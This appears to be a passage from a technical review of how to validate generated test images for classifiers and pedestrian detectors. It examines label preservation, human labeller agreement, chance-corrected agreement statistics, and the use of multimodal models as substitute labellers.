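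These percentages probably overstate how well the generators do, because the hardest images are missing. Workers disagreed about the validity of 24 to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the generator, and the study excluded those images. The classifier can also be wrong about an image whose label has changed. If the intended label was 5, people read a 1 and the classifier's output was 7, the classifier was wrong under the unrestricted definition of Song and colleagues. Riccio and Tonella count only label-preserving images as true misclassifications, so they may have left out some real errors. An approval authority could recover these errors by scoring against the human label instead of the intended one, but people would then have to label every image.

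### Why an automatic check passes the wrong digit

It would be much cheaper to let software screen the images. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Engineers originally proposed SelfOracle for driving systems. Both rest on a variational autoencoder, with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, trained on the same pictures as the classifier under test. In the simpler case, SelfOracle, the validator accepts an image $x$ if the reconstruction error is small:

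$$\|x - D(E(x))\|^2 \le \tau.$$

An autoencoder reconstructs images well when they resemble its training set and badly when they don't, so a large error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. SelfOracle sets the threshold $\tau$ by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images and cutting off a chosen share of the upper tail, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01 per cent. DAIV also accounts for the decoder's uncertainty about each pixel, and its threshold is the one that best separates training images from a set of images chosen to be unlike them. For handwritten digits, that set consisted of pictures of clothing.

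The validators accepted 84 per cent of the generated images on average, and their verdicts on validity matched people's in 78 per cent of cases. But the inequality does not include the intended label. The training set contains many house numbers showing a 1, so the autoencoder rebuilds a clean picture of a 1 accurately and the validator accepts it, even if the intended label is 5. A generator trained on the same data is good at making such typical pictures. Both validators accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers, although only 9 per cent of the valid images in that set had kept their label.

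The 78 per cent figure also overstates how well the validators judge validity. Riccio and Tonella's counts for all three kinds of picture add up to 95 images that both workers called invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of them and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, which come out in black and white and look nothing like the coloured training photographs. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including 46 that people could read. It accepted all 65 invalid images from outside the group. On ImageNet the validators agreed with people 87 per cent of the time because they accepted everything and most of the images were valid.

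Riccio and Tonella attribute the ImageNet result to the varied detail in the photographs. An autoencoder that has learned so many edges, colours and textures can rebuild almost any picture, including an incoherent patchwork that people can't recognise. Street scenes are also full of varied detail, so a reconstruction check would probably have the same weakness there. On plain images, the check often makes the opposite mistake and rejects pictures that people accept. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted, because faint noise had made the background slightly less than black and all the training digits have a purely black background.

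Some later work has kept the automatic check and added human judgement. *XMutant* (2025), a test generator, uses SelfOracle but also asks human assessors whether an image shows a digit and whether it is the intended one. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compares reconstruction error and other image measures with people's judgements of validity, on both an industrial and a public image set. Song and colleagues included a second classifier in their search to compare the digit it recognised with the intended label, but people still rejected the label of about one digit in nine.

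### What newer generators change

Riccio and Tonella did not test diffusion models. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models through the same search, so that differences in the search method would not obscure differences between the generators. They started each generator from 100 latent codes and discarded any whose first image the classifier already got wrong. A genetic algorithm then changed the codes at random, combined the best ones and tried to lower

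$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{intended}}(x) - \max_{i \ne \text{intended}} \sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. A negative value means that another class has overtaken the intended one, and the search stops. It kept 25 codes at a time and ran for up to 250 rounds.

Two people labelled each resulting image, and 364 people took part altogether. For the larger of two step sizes, the table shows how many failures the search found, how many of them the labellers agreed were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept their label. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

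| Task | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

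Altogether, the search found 1,104 apparent failures. People judged 687 of them valid, and 363 of those kept their label, so about a third were usable. Images on which the two people disagreed count as unusable here, which makes the validity figures stricter than Riccio and Tonella's. With steps a tenth of the size, the search found 715 apparent failures, of which 271 (38 per cent) were usable. Smaller steps didn't help consistently, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger ones harm validity or label preservation. They attribute this to the limits they placed on the latent codes and to the class or text prompt that continues to guide the generator.

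Diffusion models did best on the more complex photographs and worst on digits. The ImageNet rows are more relevant to road images, and the results there depend heavily on the object. People found 94 per cent of the diffusion model's teddy bear images valid, but only 56 per cent of the valid ones still showed a teddy bear. For pizzas, with the same search and type of generator, the figures were 100 and 86 per cent. An engineer who has checked a generator's images of cars therefore can't assume that its images of pedestrians are equally reliable.

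A tighter constraint can raise the share that people accept. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

A smaller $\psi$ gives more typical images and less variety. Of 25 handwritten digits that passed an automatic screen, people accepted 11 when the codes were left alone and 20 at $\psi = 0.6$, while a measure of how much the images differed from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152. At $\psi = 0.5$ people accepted 17, so a smaller $\psi$ is not always better, although samples of 25 are too small to show which value is best. On CIFAR-10 people accepted between 13 and 17 of 25, and on pictures of clothing between 22 and 25. All these images had met the screen's thresholds for similarity to the picture they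 started from, so passing the screen is again weak evidence that an image still shows what its label says.

The HyNeA method of Weissl and colleagues, which trains a small network attached to a diffusion model, has some of the better recent results. Human raters judged that 78.7 per cent of its ImageNet images kept their label, compared with 28.7 and 46.3 per cent for two earlier methods. They were unsure about the label in 2.5 per cent of cases for HyNeA and 7.5 per cent for each of the others. They also rated realism from 0 to 1, giving HyNeA 0.75 and the earlier methods 0.39 and 0.44. The study was small, with 20 usable sets of answers covering 20 HyNeA images.

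Nobody rated the driving images on which HyNeA made a detector fail. Weissl and colleagues instead relied on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They justify this by FID's correlation of 0.82 with human realism scores on ImageNet. But FID compares whole sets of images and ignores their labels, so a generator that removed the pedestrian from every street could still score well.

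### DILLEMA and the driving images that people checked

In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) did ask people about driving images. In their method, one model writes a caption for an existing image. A language model then picks out words that can change without affecting the label, suggests alternatives and rewrites the caption. For example, "a yellow bird on a twig" might become "a blue bird on a twig". A diffusion model generates a new image from the new caption, following the edges of the original so that objects stay where they were. Unlike the searches above, the method doesn't use the tested model's errors to generate images.

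Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 ImageNet pictures this way. ResNet18, a widely used classifier, misclassified 53.3 per cent of them, against 5.3 per cent of the original test pictures. In the human study, five people looked at each picture, and at least four had to agree for a verdict. They confirmed the labels of all but one of 300 pictures chosen at random (99.7 per cent), but judged only 82.7 per cent valid in a sample of 100 that ResNet18 had got wrong.

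For driving, they used SHIFT, a synthetic set of street scenes, and had people check a random sample of 100 altered images. People agreed on whether the road was still there in 93 images, and it was in 98.9 per cent of those. Vehicles were still there in all 24 images on which people agreed, and pedestrians in 11 of 13 (84.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 98 per cent). The pedestrian result is the most direct evidence so far about the woman behind the van, but it rests on only 13 images. It suggests that pedestrians are more likely to disappear than vehicles, perhaps because they take up fewer pixels and have less distinct edges for the generator to follow.

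This loss can affect the test results. Baresi and colleagues ran a segmentation model on the original and altered scenes. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 90 per cent on roads, from 97 to 87 per cent on vehicles, and from 72 to 38 per cent on pedestrians. Suppose that 15 per cent of the pixels labelled "pedestrian" no longer showed one, in line with the human check, and that the model correctly gave them some other class. Those pixels alone would lower the measured accuracy on pedestrians from 72 to about 61 per cent, so roughly a third of the apparent drop would come from wrong labels. This estimate is rough because the human check counted images rather than pixels, but the possible error is too large to ignore when concluding that a model cannot recognise pedestrians.

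The 13 images were also a random sample. Nobody has reported what proportion of the pedestrians that the model missed were still in the images, and it may well be lower than in that sample.

### Why better detectors need stricter checks

As the earlier pedestrian example showed, faulty labels are more common among the images the detector fails on than among all the generated images. How much more common depends on the detector's error rate.

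Let $q$ be the share of generated images with a wrong label, $a$ the chance that the detector appears to fail on one of these, and $e$ its error rate on images with sound labels. By Bayes' rule, the share of recorded failures that come from faulty labels is

$$P(\text{faulty label} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)e}.$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 100 have a wrong label, and the detector appears to fail on 95 of them. It is also wrong on 5 per cent of the 9,900 correctly labelled images, which adds 495 failures. Label faults therefore account for 95 of the 590 recorded failures, or about 16 per cent. A better detector, wrong on only 1 per cent of the correctly labelled images, would fail on 99 of them. The wrong labels would still produce 95 recorded failures, so their share would rise to about 49 per cent even though the generator was no worse.

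Selection can explain only a small part of DILLEMA's drop from 99.7 to 82.7 per cent, because ResNet18 was wrong so often. If one image in 300 has a faulty label and ResNet18 appeared to fail on all such images, they would make up about 0.6 per cent of its failures. Even if the true rate were about 1.8 per cent, the top of the confidence interval, the share would be 3.5 per cent, not 17.3. If 17.3 per cent of ResNet18's failures were faulty, then at least 9 per cent of all the generated images would be, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 of them instead of one. Baresi and colleagues used two types of question, and they describe the second check as asking whether images were "valid and interpretable". A stricter question in the second check likely explains much of the gap. The two percentages therefore probably don't measure the same thing, and it would be a mistake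 to read their difference as the size of the selection effect.

Selection matters much more for a detector good enough to be considered for approval. The next table continues the example with 10,000 images. The fourth column assumes that people catch 90 per cent of the label faults among the failures and never reject an image whose label is correct. The last column shows the proportion of faults they would have to catch to reduce the faulty share to about 2 per cent.

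| Detector's error rate on sound images | Recorded failures | Faulty share, unchecked | Faulty share after catching 90% | Catch rate needed for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 590 | 16% | 2% | 90% |
| 1% | 194 | 49% | 9% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 91% | 49% | 99.8% |

With a checking procedure that is adequate for the first detector, half of the failures listed for the third are not real. Unchecked counts also understate progress. The second detector makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but its recorded failures fall only to a third. The third detector makes a fiftieth as many errors as the first and still records 105 failures, mostly because the 95 label faults remain in the count. If an authority allowed at most 50 failures on such a test, a detector could hardly pass without copying the mistakes in the labels.

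The calculation holds $q$ fixed, which is reasonable for a method like DILLEMA that generates images without regard to the model's answers. An adversarial search, however, keeps changing an image until the detector appears to fail. A better detector may require more changes, and each extra change could make the pedestrian unrecognizable. In an earlier human study, Riccio and Tonella found that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the search targeted a high-quality model than a poor one. The catch rates in the table are therefore probably too low for this kind of generator. An authority would have to tighten the human check as detectors improve, although there will be fewer failures to check each time.

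## What agreement among human labellers establishes

In the earlier example, the detector was wrong on 1 per cent of sound images, and people had to catch 98 per cent of the label faults among its failures. Whether a panel can do that depends on its size, how the tester combines the answers, and what question the tester asks.

### How the task shapes the answers

The wording of a question can change how much labellers agree. Suppose a tester shows people an image of a street at dusk and asks, "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" Because they now know what to look for, people who would otherwise have seen only a dark shape may all say yes, which can hide disagreement. If the tester instead asks what they see, some will name a van and the street lamps but leave out a woman they would have recognised if asked about her, which can create disagreement.

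The same thing happens with multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had one such model label photographs of everyday scenes. Given a list of possible objects, it found 94.8 per cent of those present, but only 65.6 per cent of the objects it named were there. Asked about one object at a time, it found 91.7 per cent, and 75.8 per cent of those it named were there. The researchers explain that when an object is tiny or partly hidden, the list leads the model to add objects that usually appear together, whereas the yes/no question leads it to miss faint ones. People may react differently, but a tester who gives them a list should at least check whether its contents change their answers.

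Labellers who must choose a single label can also disagree when both are right. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs and let annotators name every class present. More than one class fitted 37.9 per cent of the photographs, and none fitted 4.3 per cent, so a single-label test could produce such disagreements on many of them. A street scene nearly always contains several objects, so the tester has to mark the region in question. The mark suggests that the region contains a relevant object, unless the tester also marks empty patches and litter bins.

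Labellers who have no "cannot tell" option must guess at a blur, and if it is beside a parked van they may all guess "pedestrian", because people often stand there. Hurried workers can use the option to skip hard images, however, and it needs a precise meaning. A click on Song and colleagues' "N/A" button, for instance, could mean that the image showed a smear or that it showed a clear object of the wrong kind.

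Labellers who see the whole scene can infer a partly hidden person from context, such as a van and a kerb. The detector also receives the whole scene, so these labels are the fairer comparison, but labels from a crop can show whether people agreed because of the setting or because the visible pixels were enough. If labellers watch video and a woman steps out a second later, they will all agree that she was in the earlier frame, although that frame alone may have been ambiguous. A detector that works on single frames should therefore be judged against labels from single frames. Unlike drivers, labellers can also usually look for as long as they like.

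An attention check, like the one in Riccio and Tonella's study, removes people who click without looking, but it doesn't measure how often attentive people are wrong. A tester can measure this by mixing in real photographs whose contents are known from later frames or another sensor. Generated images can't serve this purpose because there is no real street to check the answers against. The real photographs should be about as dark and cluttered as the generated ones. Song and colleagues checked their workers with ordinary digits, which did not test whether they could read distorted digits equally well.

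Measuring a low error rate takes many photographs. If a panel labels 75 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the panel would have to label 299 without a mistake.

### What a unanimous panel proves

Let $p$ be the share of suitable people who would give the majority answer to an image. If a tester picks $n$ suitable people at random and they answer independently, all $n$ give that answer with probability $p^n$. If one person in five would answer differently, two labellers still both give the majority answer 64 per cent of the time.

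The calculation also works in reverse. After $n$ unanimous answers, the 95 per cent lower bound on $p$ is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n},$$

because with any smaller $p$ a unanimous result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The middle columns below show how often the whole panel gives the majority answer (or, in the column for an even split, one particular answer).

| Labellers | 1 in 50 would dissent | 1 in 5 would dissent | Even split | Lower bound on $p$ if unanimous |
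|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 94% | 51% | 13% | 37% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 3% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 11% | 0.1% | 74% |

Five labellers can therefore all give the same answer for an image even if more than two in five people would disagree with them. Raising the lower bound on agreement to 90 per cent takes 29 unanimous labellers and raising it to 95 per cent takes 59, and few testers would pay for that many on every image.

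Requiring a large panel to be unanimous also discards good images. With ten labellers, it rejects 18 per cent of the images on which only one person in fifty would dissent, perhaps by misclicking. If the tester allows one of the ten to dissent, 98 per cent of these clear images pass, but so do 38 per cent of the images on which one person in five would dissent. With twenty labellers and two dissenters allowed, 99 per cent of the clear images and 21 per cent of the more disputed ones pass.

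An image whose label is plainly wrong is easier to catch. If the generator has turned the woman into something that only three people in ten would still call a pedestrian, two labellers would both accept the label 9 per cent of the time, three would all accept it 2.7 per cent of the time, and five only 0.2 per cent. Three labellers would therefore nearly reach the 98 per cent catch rate, and five would exceed it. The most important assumption here is that the labellers err independently.

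### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers often report one figure for a whole set of labels. The simplest is the share of images on which labellers agree, but this can be high merely because one answer is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled at random among the images. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

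Take two labellers who judge whether each of 100 images contains a pedestrian. In one set they both say yes to 48 images and no to 48, and they disagree on four. They have given 200 answers, 100 of each kind, so

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 100}{200 \times 199} = 0.503, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.04}{0.503} = 0.92.$$

In another set, both labellers say yes to 95 images and no to one, and they again disagree on four. There are now 194 yeses and six noes, so $D_e$ falls to 0.058 and $\alpha$ is only 0.32. Raw agreement is 96 per cent in both sets, but in the second, two people who said yes to nearly everything without looking would have agreed almost as often.

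*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a set of questions about images. Annotators marked answers proposed by a model as correct or incorrect, and they agreed 98.3 per cent of the time over 2,160 items, with an alpha of 0.86. Together, these figures imply that they rejected only about 6 or 7 per cent of the answers.

Neither figure measures agreement on a particular image. In the first set above, alpha is 0.92 although the labellers are evenly divided on four images. If a detector fails on those four and one other, the labellers agree on only one of its five failures. A manufacturer contesting a failed test would be right to ask for the labellers' answers on those five images, whatever the alpha for the set. A tester therefore needs to keep every labeller's answer for every image, and should also calculate agreement separately for the images on which the detector failed.

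### The contest that required unambiguous images

Brown and colleagues' 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest had an unusually detailed rule for deciding which images counted. At least three labellers would say, separately for each submission, whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no", or "I'm not sure" with a best guess of yes or no. To give a "definitely" answer, a labeller also had to be confident that nobody else would guess the opposite.

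Brown and colleagues accepted an image only if every labeller said "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other. The largest bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part outside the frame or behind another object. They excluded paintings, toys and sculptures but allowed photorealistic renderings.

Asking labellers to predict one another's answers gets more information from a small panel. A labeller who sees a bicycle but realises that others might not will choose "I'm not sure", so even one labeller can reveal an ambiguity. However, a labeller who distrusts the others may reject a clear image.

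Three labellers are still few when attackers can try again. If only half of people would confidently call an image a bicycle, the chance that three labellers would all do so is 12.5 per cent. The rules allowed a team up to ten attacks a day, and suggested that an attacker could usually replace a rejected image with a similar one. If new labellers judged each of ten such images, the chance that at least one would pass is 74 per cent. Defenders could appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or decide for itself. An approval test would need a similar safeguard, because a search for failures also produces many near-copies of the same doubtful scene.

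The rule would exclude the woman behind the van, because the van hides part of her and her whole bounding box would cover less than 1 per cent of a 1024 by 2048 pixel image. Excluding small and partly hidden objects makes the label nearly certain, and is acceptable in a contest about birds and bicycles. But a road test with the same rule would leave out many of the pedestrians that detectors are most likely to miss.

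The full contest seems never to have taken place. The organisers first ran a warm-up that used fixed attacks on existing photographs. By April 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, Chongli Qin and colleagues had claimed to solve the warm-up, and the organisers were preparing to launch the main phase. Brown and colleagues' code was last changed in September 2020. In the questions listed in Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, users asked whether the contest had been abandoned, what "occluded" means and which of the supplied images are unambiguous. Some readers were therefore unsure how to apply even this detailed rule, and it was apparently never tested against the determined attackers Brown and colleagues had in mind when they wrote it.

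### Labels that are sets of acceptable answers

A test can also keep images that have more than one reasonable answer. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to insert 50 types of unusual object, from deer to oil spills, into 29 driving scenes. The driving model being tested has to choose a speed action, such as slowing down or stopping, and a steering action, such as keeping the lane or nudging left. The label is the set of all acceptable pairs. For a living creature in the lane, for example, both yielding and stopping may be acceptable.

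Three reviewers independently labelled 1,768 images. They gave identical sets for 78.51 per cent and settled the remaining 380 images by discussion. Tang and colleagues counted any difference as disagreement, even one extra acceptable pair. Their version of alpha is more lenient because it gives partial credit for overlapping sets.

| Type of object | Images with any disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
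| Living creatures and people | 20.69% | 0.817 |
| Other movable objects | 18.73% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards | 35.63% | 0.692 |
| Full blockages | 16.55% | 0.783 |
| Harmless distractions | 16.32% | 0.771 |
| All images | 21.49% | 0.825 |

Reviewers disagreed less often about full blockages than about living creatures, yet alpha is lower for blockages. This is probably because nearly all blockages call for slowing or stopping, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Alpha is higher for the whole set than for any single group, probably because pooling makes the answers more varied and so raises the disagreement expected by chance. An authority that required an alpha of at least 0.8 would accept the whole set but reject three of its five groups if it assessed them separately.

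Road hazards such as potholes and broken glass caused the most trouble. Tang and colleagues attribute this to genuine ambiguity about whether to carry on cautiously, steer around the hazard or stop. The reviewers may well have agreed about what the object was.

Tang and colleagues told the reviewers the type and position of each inserted object. The test includes pairs of lookalikes, such as a pothole and a harmless dark stain on the road. If the editing model draws a pothole that looks like a stain, all three reviewers will probably still label it a pothole because they know it is meant to be one. A rule-based program had also proposed candidate answers before the human review. If reviewers saw those proposals, some of the 78.51 per cent reflects agreement with the program.

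The reviewers sometimes overruled the intended label, changing it to keeping speed and lane when the editing model had put an object outside the vehicle's path. The published test also contains a second version of each image with the background vehicles removed. Tang and colleagues derived the labels for these 1,768 images from the first set, so the agreement figures cover only half of the test's 3,536 images.

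In a separate check, five people rated 250 of the generated images mixed with 75 real photographs, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the generated images averaged 4.31 for realism and the real photographs 4.58. The second score is a baseline for the first, because these raters did not give full marks even to real photographs. The raters judged realism and plausibility, so the study does not measure how often the labels are wrong.

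A detector test could also use acceptable sets. If people are divided over whether a distant figure is walking or pushing a bicycle, the label could be {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the detector would fail only if it reported something else or nothing. This does not work for the shape at the edge of the van if people are divided between a pedestrian and nothing. Including "nothing" in the set would mean that no miss counted as a failure, but excluding it would penalise the detector for giving the same answer as half of the labellers.

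### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Labellers can agree and still be wrong if something misleads them all. If five labellers each independently make mistakes on 5 per cent of images, all five will make mistakes on the same image about three times in ten million. But if one faulty image in twenty contains a cue that fools everybody, no panel, however large, will catch more than 95 per cent of the faults, which is less than the 98 per cent that the detector in the earlier example needed.

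Labellers can agree on a wrong answer because the picture or the tester gave them all the same cue. A generator trained on street scenes may put a dark upright smear where pedestrians usually stand, and labellers who expect a pedestrian there will see one. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, annotators saw the model's proposed answer before judging it. Their alpha of 0.86 measures how consistently they accepted or rejected the proposals, and would be just as high if a plausible wrong answer had persuaded all of them.

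Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the 20 classes that a model rated most likely for each image, to help them remember ImageNet's long list. They acknowledge that this might bias the labels, but say it prevented many omissions. They then took images whose new labels differed from those given by GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, and showed annotators the competing labels without naming their sources. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

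Kisel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the first labels still contained many errors. That is plausible, because the sources were anonymous and the annotators looked at each image again. But people may also accept a reasonable suggestion just because they are shown it. To separate the two explanations, a tester could include some suggestions known to be wrong and count how often annotators accept them. For road images, one group could see "pedestrian" among the options for the shape behind the van while another group answered an open question. If far more people in the first group report a pedestrian, the list caused some of their agreement.

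### Multimodal models as labellers

Replacing people with models would make much larger panels affordable. Xie and colleagues estimate that a model can label images for as little as a thousandth of the human cost. They put label quality at about 50 to 80 per cent of the human level, highest for common objects such as people and cars and lowest for rare or ambiguous classes. Pedestrians are common, but a search for failures selects unusual images of them, which models may label less well.

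A large panel of models also provides fewer independent answers than its size suggests. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) examined 17 vision-language models from eight families and found that their errors overlapped so much that they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions, the majority was wrong although the best single model was right. By the formula above, 17 independent unanimous answers would put the lower bound on agreement at 84 per cent, but three would put it at only 37 per cent. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes selected examples in which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while largely ignoring the relevant part of the picture.

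Models may also label questions as faulty less often than people do. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers reviewed 127 questions on which a model had apparently made an error, and by majority marked 15.7 per cent as badly annotated or ambiguous. The corresponding figures were 2.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is hard to interpret because the sample deliberately included extra questions that one of the models had flagged, and because the models' percentages probably describe a larger set, since neither corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 127.

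The same check shows why raw agreement is a poor reason to trust a substitute for human labellers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human majority on 84.3 per cent of the 127 questions, but a program that always answered "genuine model error" would have got the same score, because people had given that verdict on 107 of them. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, at 88.2 per cent.

Statistical tests exist for deciding whether a model can replace human labellers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs only a modest set of examples labelled by several people, and found that models could sometimes replace the human labellers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead checks whether agreement stays about as high when a model's labels replace a person's. It also reports that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

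These procedures assume that the labelled examples represent the images the model will label later. Passing on ordinary street photographs does not show that a model works on images chosen because a detector failed on them, so a tester would still have to collect human labels for a sample of those failures. The tests also use human answers as the standard, so a model that shares people's mistakes can pass.

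A labelling model may also make the same errors as the detector under test. If both miss the woman behind the van for the same reason, the labelling model will report that no pedestrian is visible, and the tester will discard a detector error as a label fault. That mistake favours the manufacturer and does not show up in the results. It is safer to let models flag doubtful images for closer inspection and have people confirm every image before the tester removes it or counts it against the detector.

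## Telling a detector error from an ambiguous image

A recorded failure shows only that the detector's output differs from the label on file. After people have labelled an apparent failure, the tester still has to decide what caused it. There are at least six possible causes, and only one is a detector error.

### Six causes of a recorded failure

Suppose the file lists a pedestrian behind the van and the detector has reported nobody there.

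| Cause | Example | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intended label | The generator has drawn a folded parasol | Fresh labellers agree with one another but not with the file |
| Ambiguous content | A dark upright shape could be a person or a post | Careful labellers stay divided after clearer instructions |
| Artefact | A smear runs along the woman's outline | Labellers see a pedestrian, and the detector finds her once somebody repairs the flaw |
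| Disagreement over the box | The detector has boxed only her visible half | The class and place are right, and the box matches one that some annotators would draw |
| Object outside the task's scope | The figure is a shop-window dummy | Labellers agree on what it is, and the task has no class for it |
| Genuine detector error | A woman is plainly visible and has no box | Labellers confirm the label, and the miss persists after the tester has ruled out the other causes |

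A tester usually identifies a genuine detector error by ruling out artefacts and ambiguity, so careless checking inflates the count of genuine errors. The one direct check is to run the detector on the original photograph, which no generator has changed. If the detector misses a woman in both the original and the generated image, an artefact can't be the reason.

An object is outside the task's scope if the written list of classes doesn't cover it. A detector should report nothing at a dummy, so reporting a pedestrian there is a false detection. If the list has no class for animals, a detector that doesn't report a deer is working as specified, but the vehicle still must not hit the deer. The tester should then send the case to whoever wrote the list.

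### Pedestrians that people disagree about

These problems are already common in ordinary photographs, before a generator adds its own. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why annotators disagree about pedestrians. Sometimes the image lacks the necessary detail because the person is far away, blurred, badly lit or partly hidden. Other times, annotators see the same thing but the class definitions don't settle what to call it. Under a common rule, anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and anyone with both feet on the vehicle is a rider. If a parked car hides the feet of a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, annotators can't apply the rule.

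A tester can often settle a dispute over definitions by adding a sentence to the instructions, but no instruction can restore detail that the image lacks. If labellers still disagree after the tester has clarified the rule, the image is probably ambiguous. Schwirten and colleagues warn that testers can't keep adding rules, because labellers forget them when the guide gets too long.

To measure ambiguity, they use the question of whether the object is a human being, with the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Their formula simplifies to

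$$A = 1 - \frac{|n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers of all three kinds. The score is 0 if everybody says yes or everybody says no, and 1 if the two sides are equal or nobody can tell. Eight yeses and two noes give 0.4, while eight yeses and two "can't tell" answers give 0.2. An opposing answer therefore adds twice as much ambiguity as an undecided one.

Schwirten and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector on EuroCity Persons, a set of labelled European street scenes, and trained it again after removing every person with an ambiguity score of 0.65 or more. If all labellers answer yes or no, that cut-off removes cases where the majority is no larger than about two-thirds. The second detector had better precision, meaning that a larger share of its detections were right, but it found slightly fewer pedestrians. It also did better on the benchmark's main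 measure, which weighs misses against false detections, except on heavily hidden pedestrians. They found that ambiguous people were disproportionately hidden, so the second detector had seen fewer hidden people in training.

Removing ambiguous people from the test set improved every measure for both detectors. The results improved because the test had become easier, mostly because it excluded people behind obstacles, and not because either detector had become better.

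Schwirten and colleagues' measure of ambiguity has a weakness. EuroCity Persons has only one label per person, so they used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. They say the model predicts the answers accurately, but it may also give high ambiguity scores to people who are hard for models and easy for humans. Removing those people would improve a detector's results too. The question about human beings also leaves out disputes over whether someone is a pedestrian or a rider, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better class definition would help.

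### What repeated judgements found in KITTI

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) collected repeated answers from people about pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of street photographs. Annotators first marked and boxed all the people they could find. Eleven annotators then said whether each box contained a real human, and eleven said what the person was doing. If they disagreed a lot, eleven more answered each question.

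Penquitt and colleagues give each box a soft label, a probability in place of a single answer. They calculate it by multiplying the share of people who saw a real human by the share who said that the person was walking, running or standing. Three experts separately rated 200 of the boxes as "clearly", "maybe" or "no". The soft labels averaged 0.48 for boxes rated "maybe" and about 0.8 for those rated "clearly", so they match the experts' impressions well.

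Multiplying the two shares can exclude someone whom nearly every annotator recognises as a person. Suppose ten of eleven annotators call the woman behind the van a human, but only eight say that she is standing or walking, because the van hides her legs. Her soft label is $0.91 \times 0.73 = 0.66$, so at a cut-off of 0.8 she does not count as a pedestrian. A road test should keep the two answers separate, since a vehicle has to avoid her whatever she is doing.

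Penquitt and colleagues then compared their labels with KITTI's original ones on 1,497 images, which had 896 pedestrian boxes. They call a pedestrian overlooked if no original box touches the new one, and a box misfitting if the two overlap with an IoU below 0.5. The counts below exclude regions that KITTI's creators had marked to be ignored.

| Smallest box height counted | Overlooked, soft label at least 0.5 | Overlooked, at least 0.8 | Misfitting, at least 0.5 | Misfitting, at least 0.8 |
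|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 341 | 121 | 173 | 112 |
| 25 pixels | 228 | 97 | 156 | 109 |
| 40 pixels | 91 | 42 | 114 | 87 |

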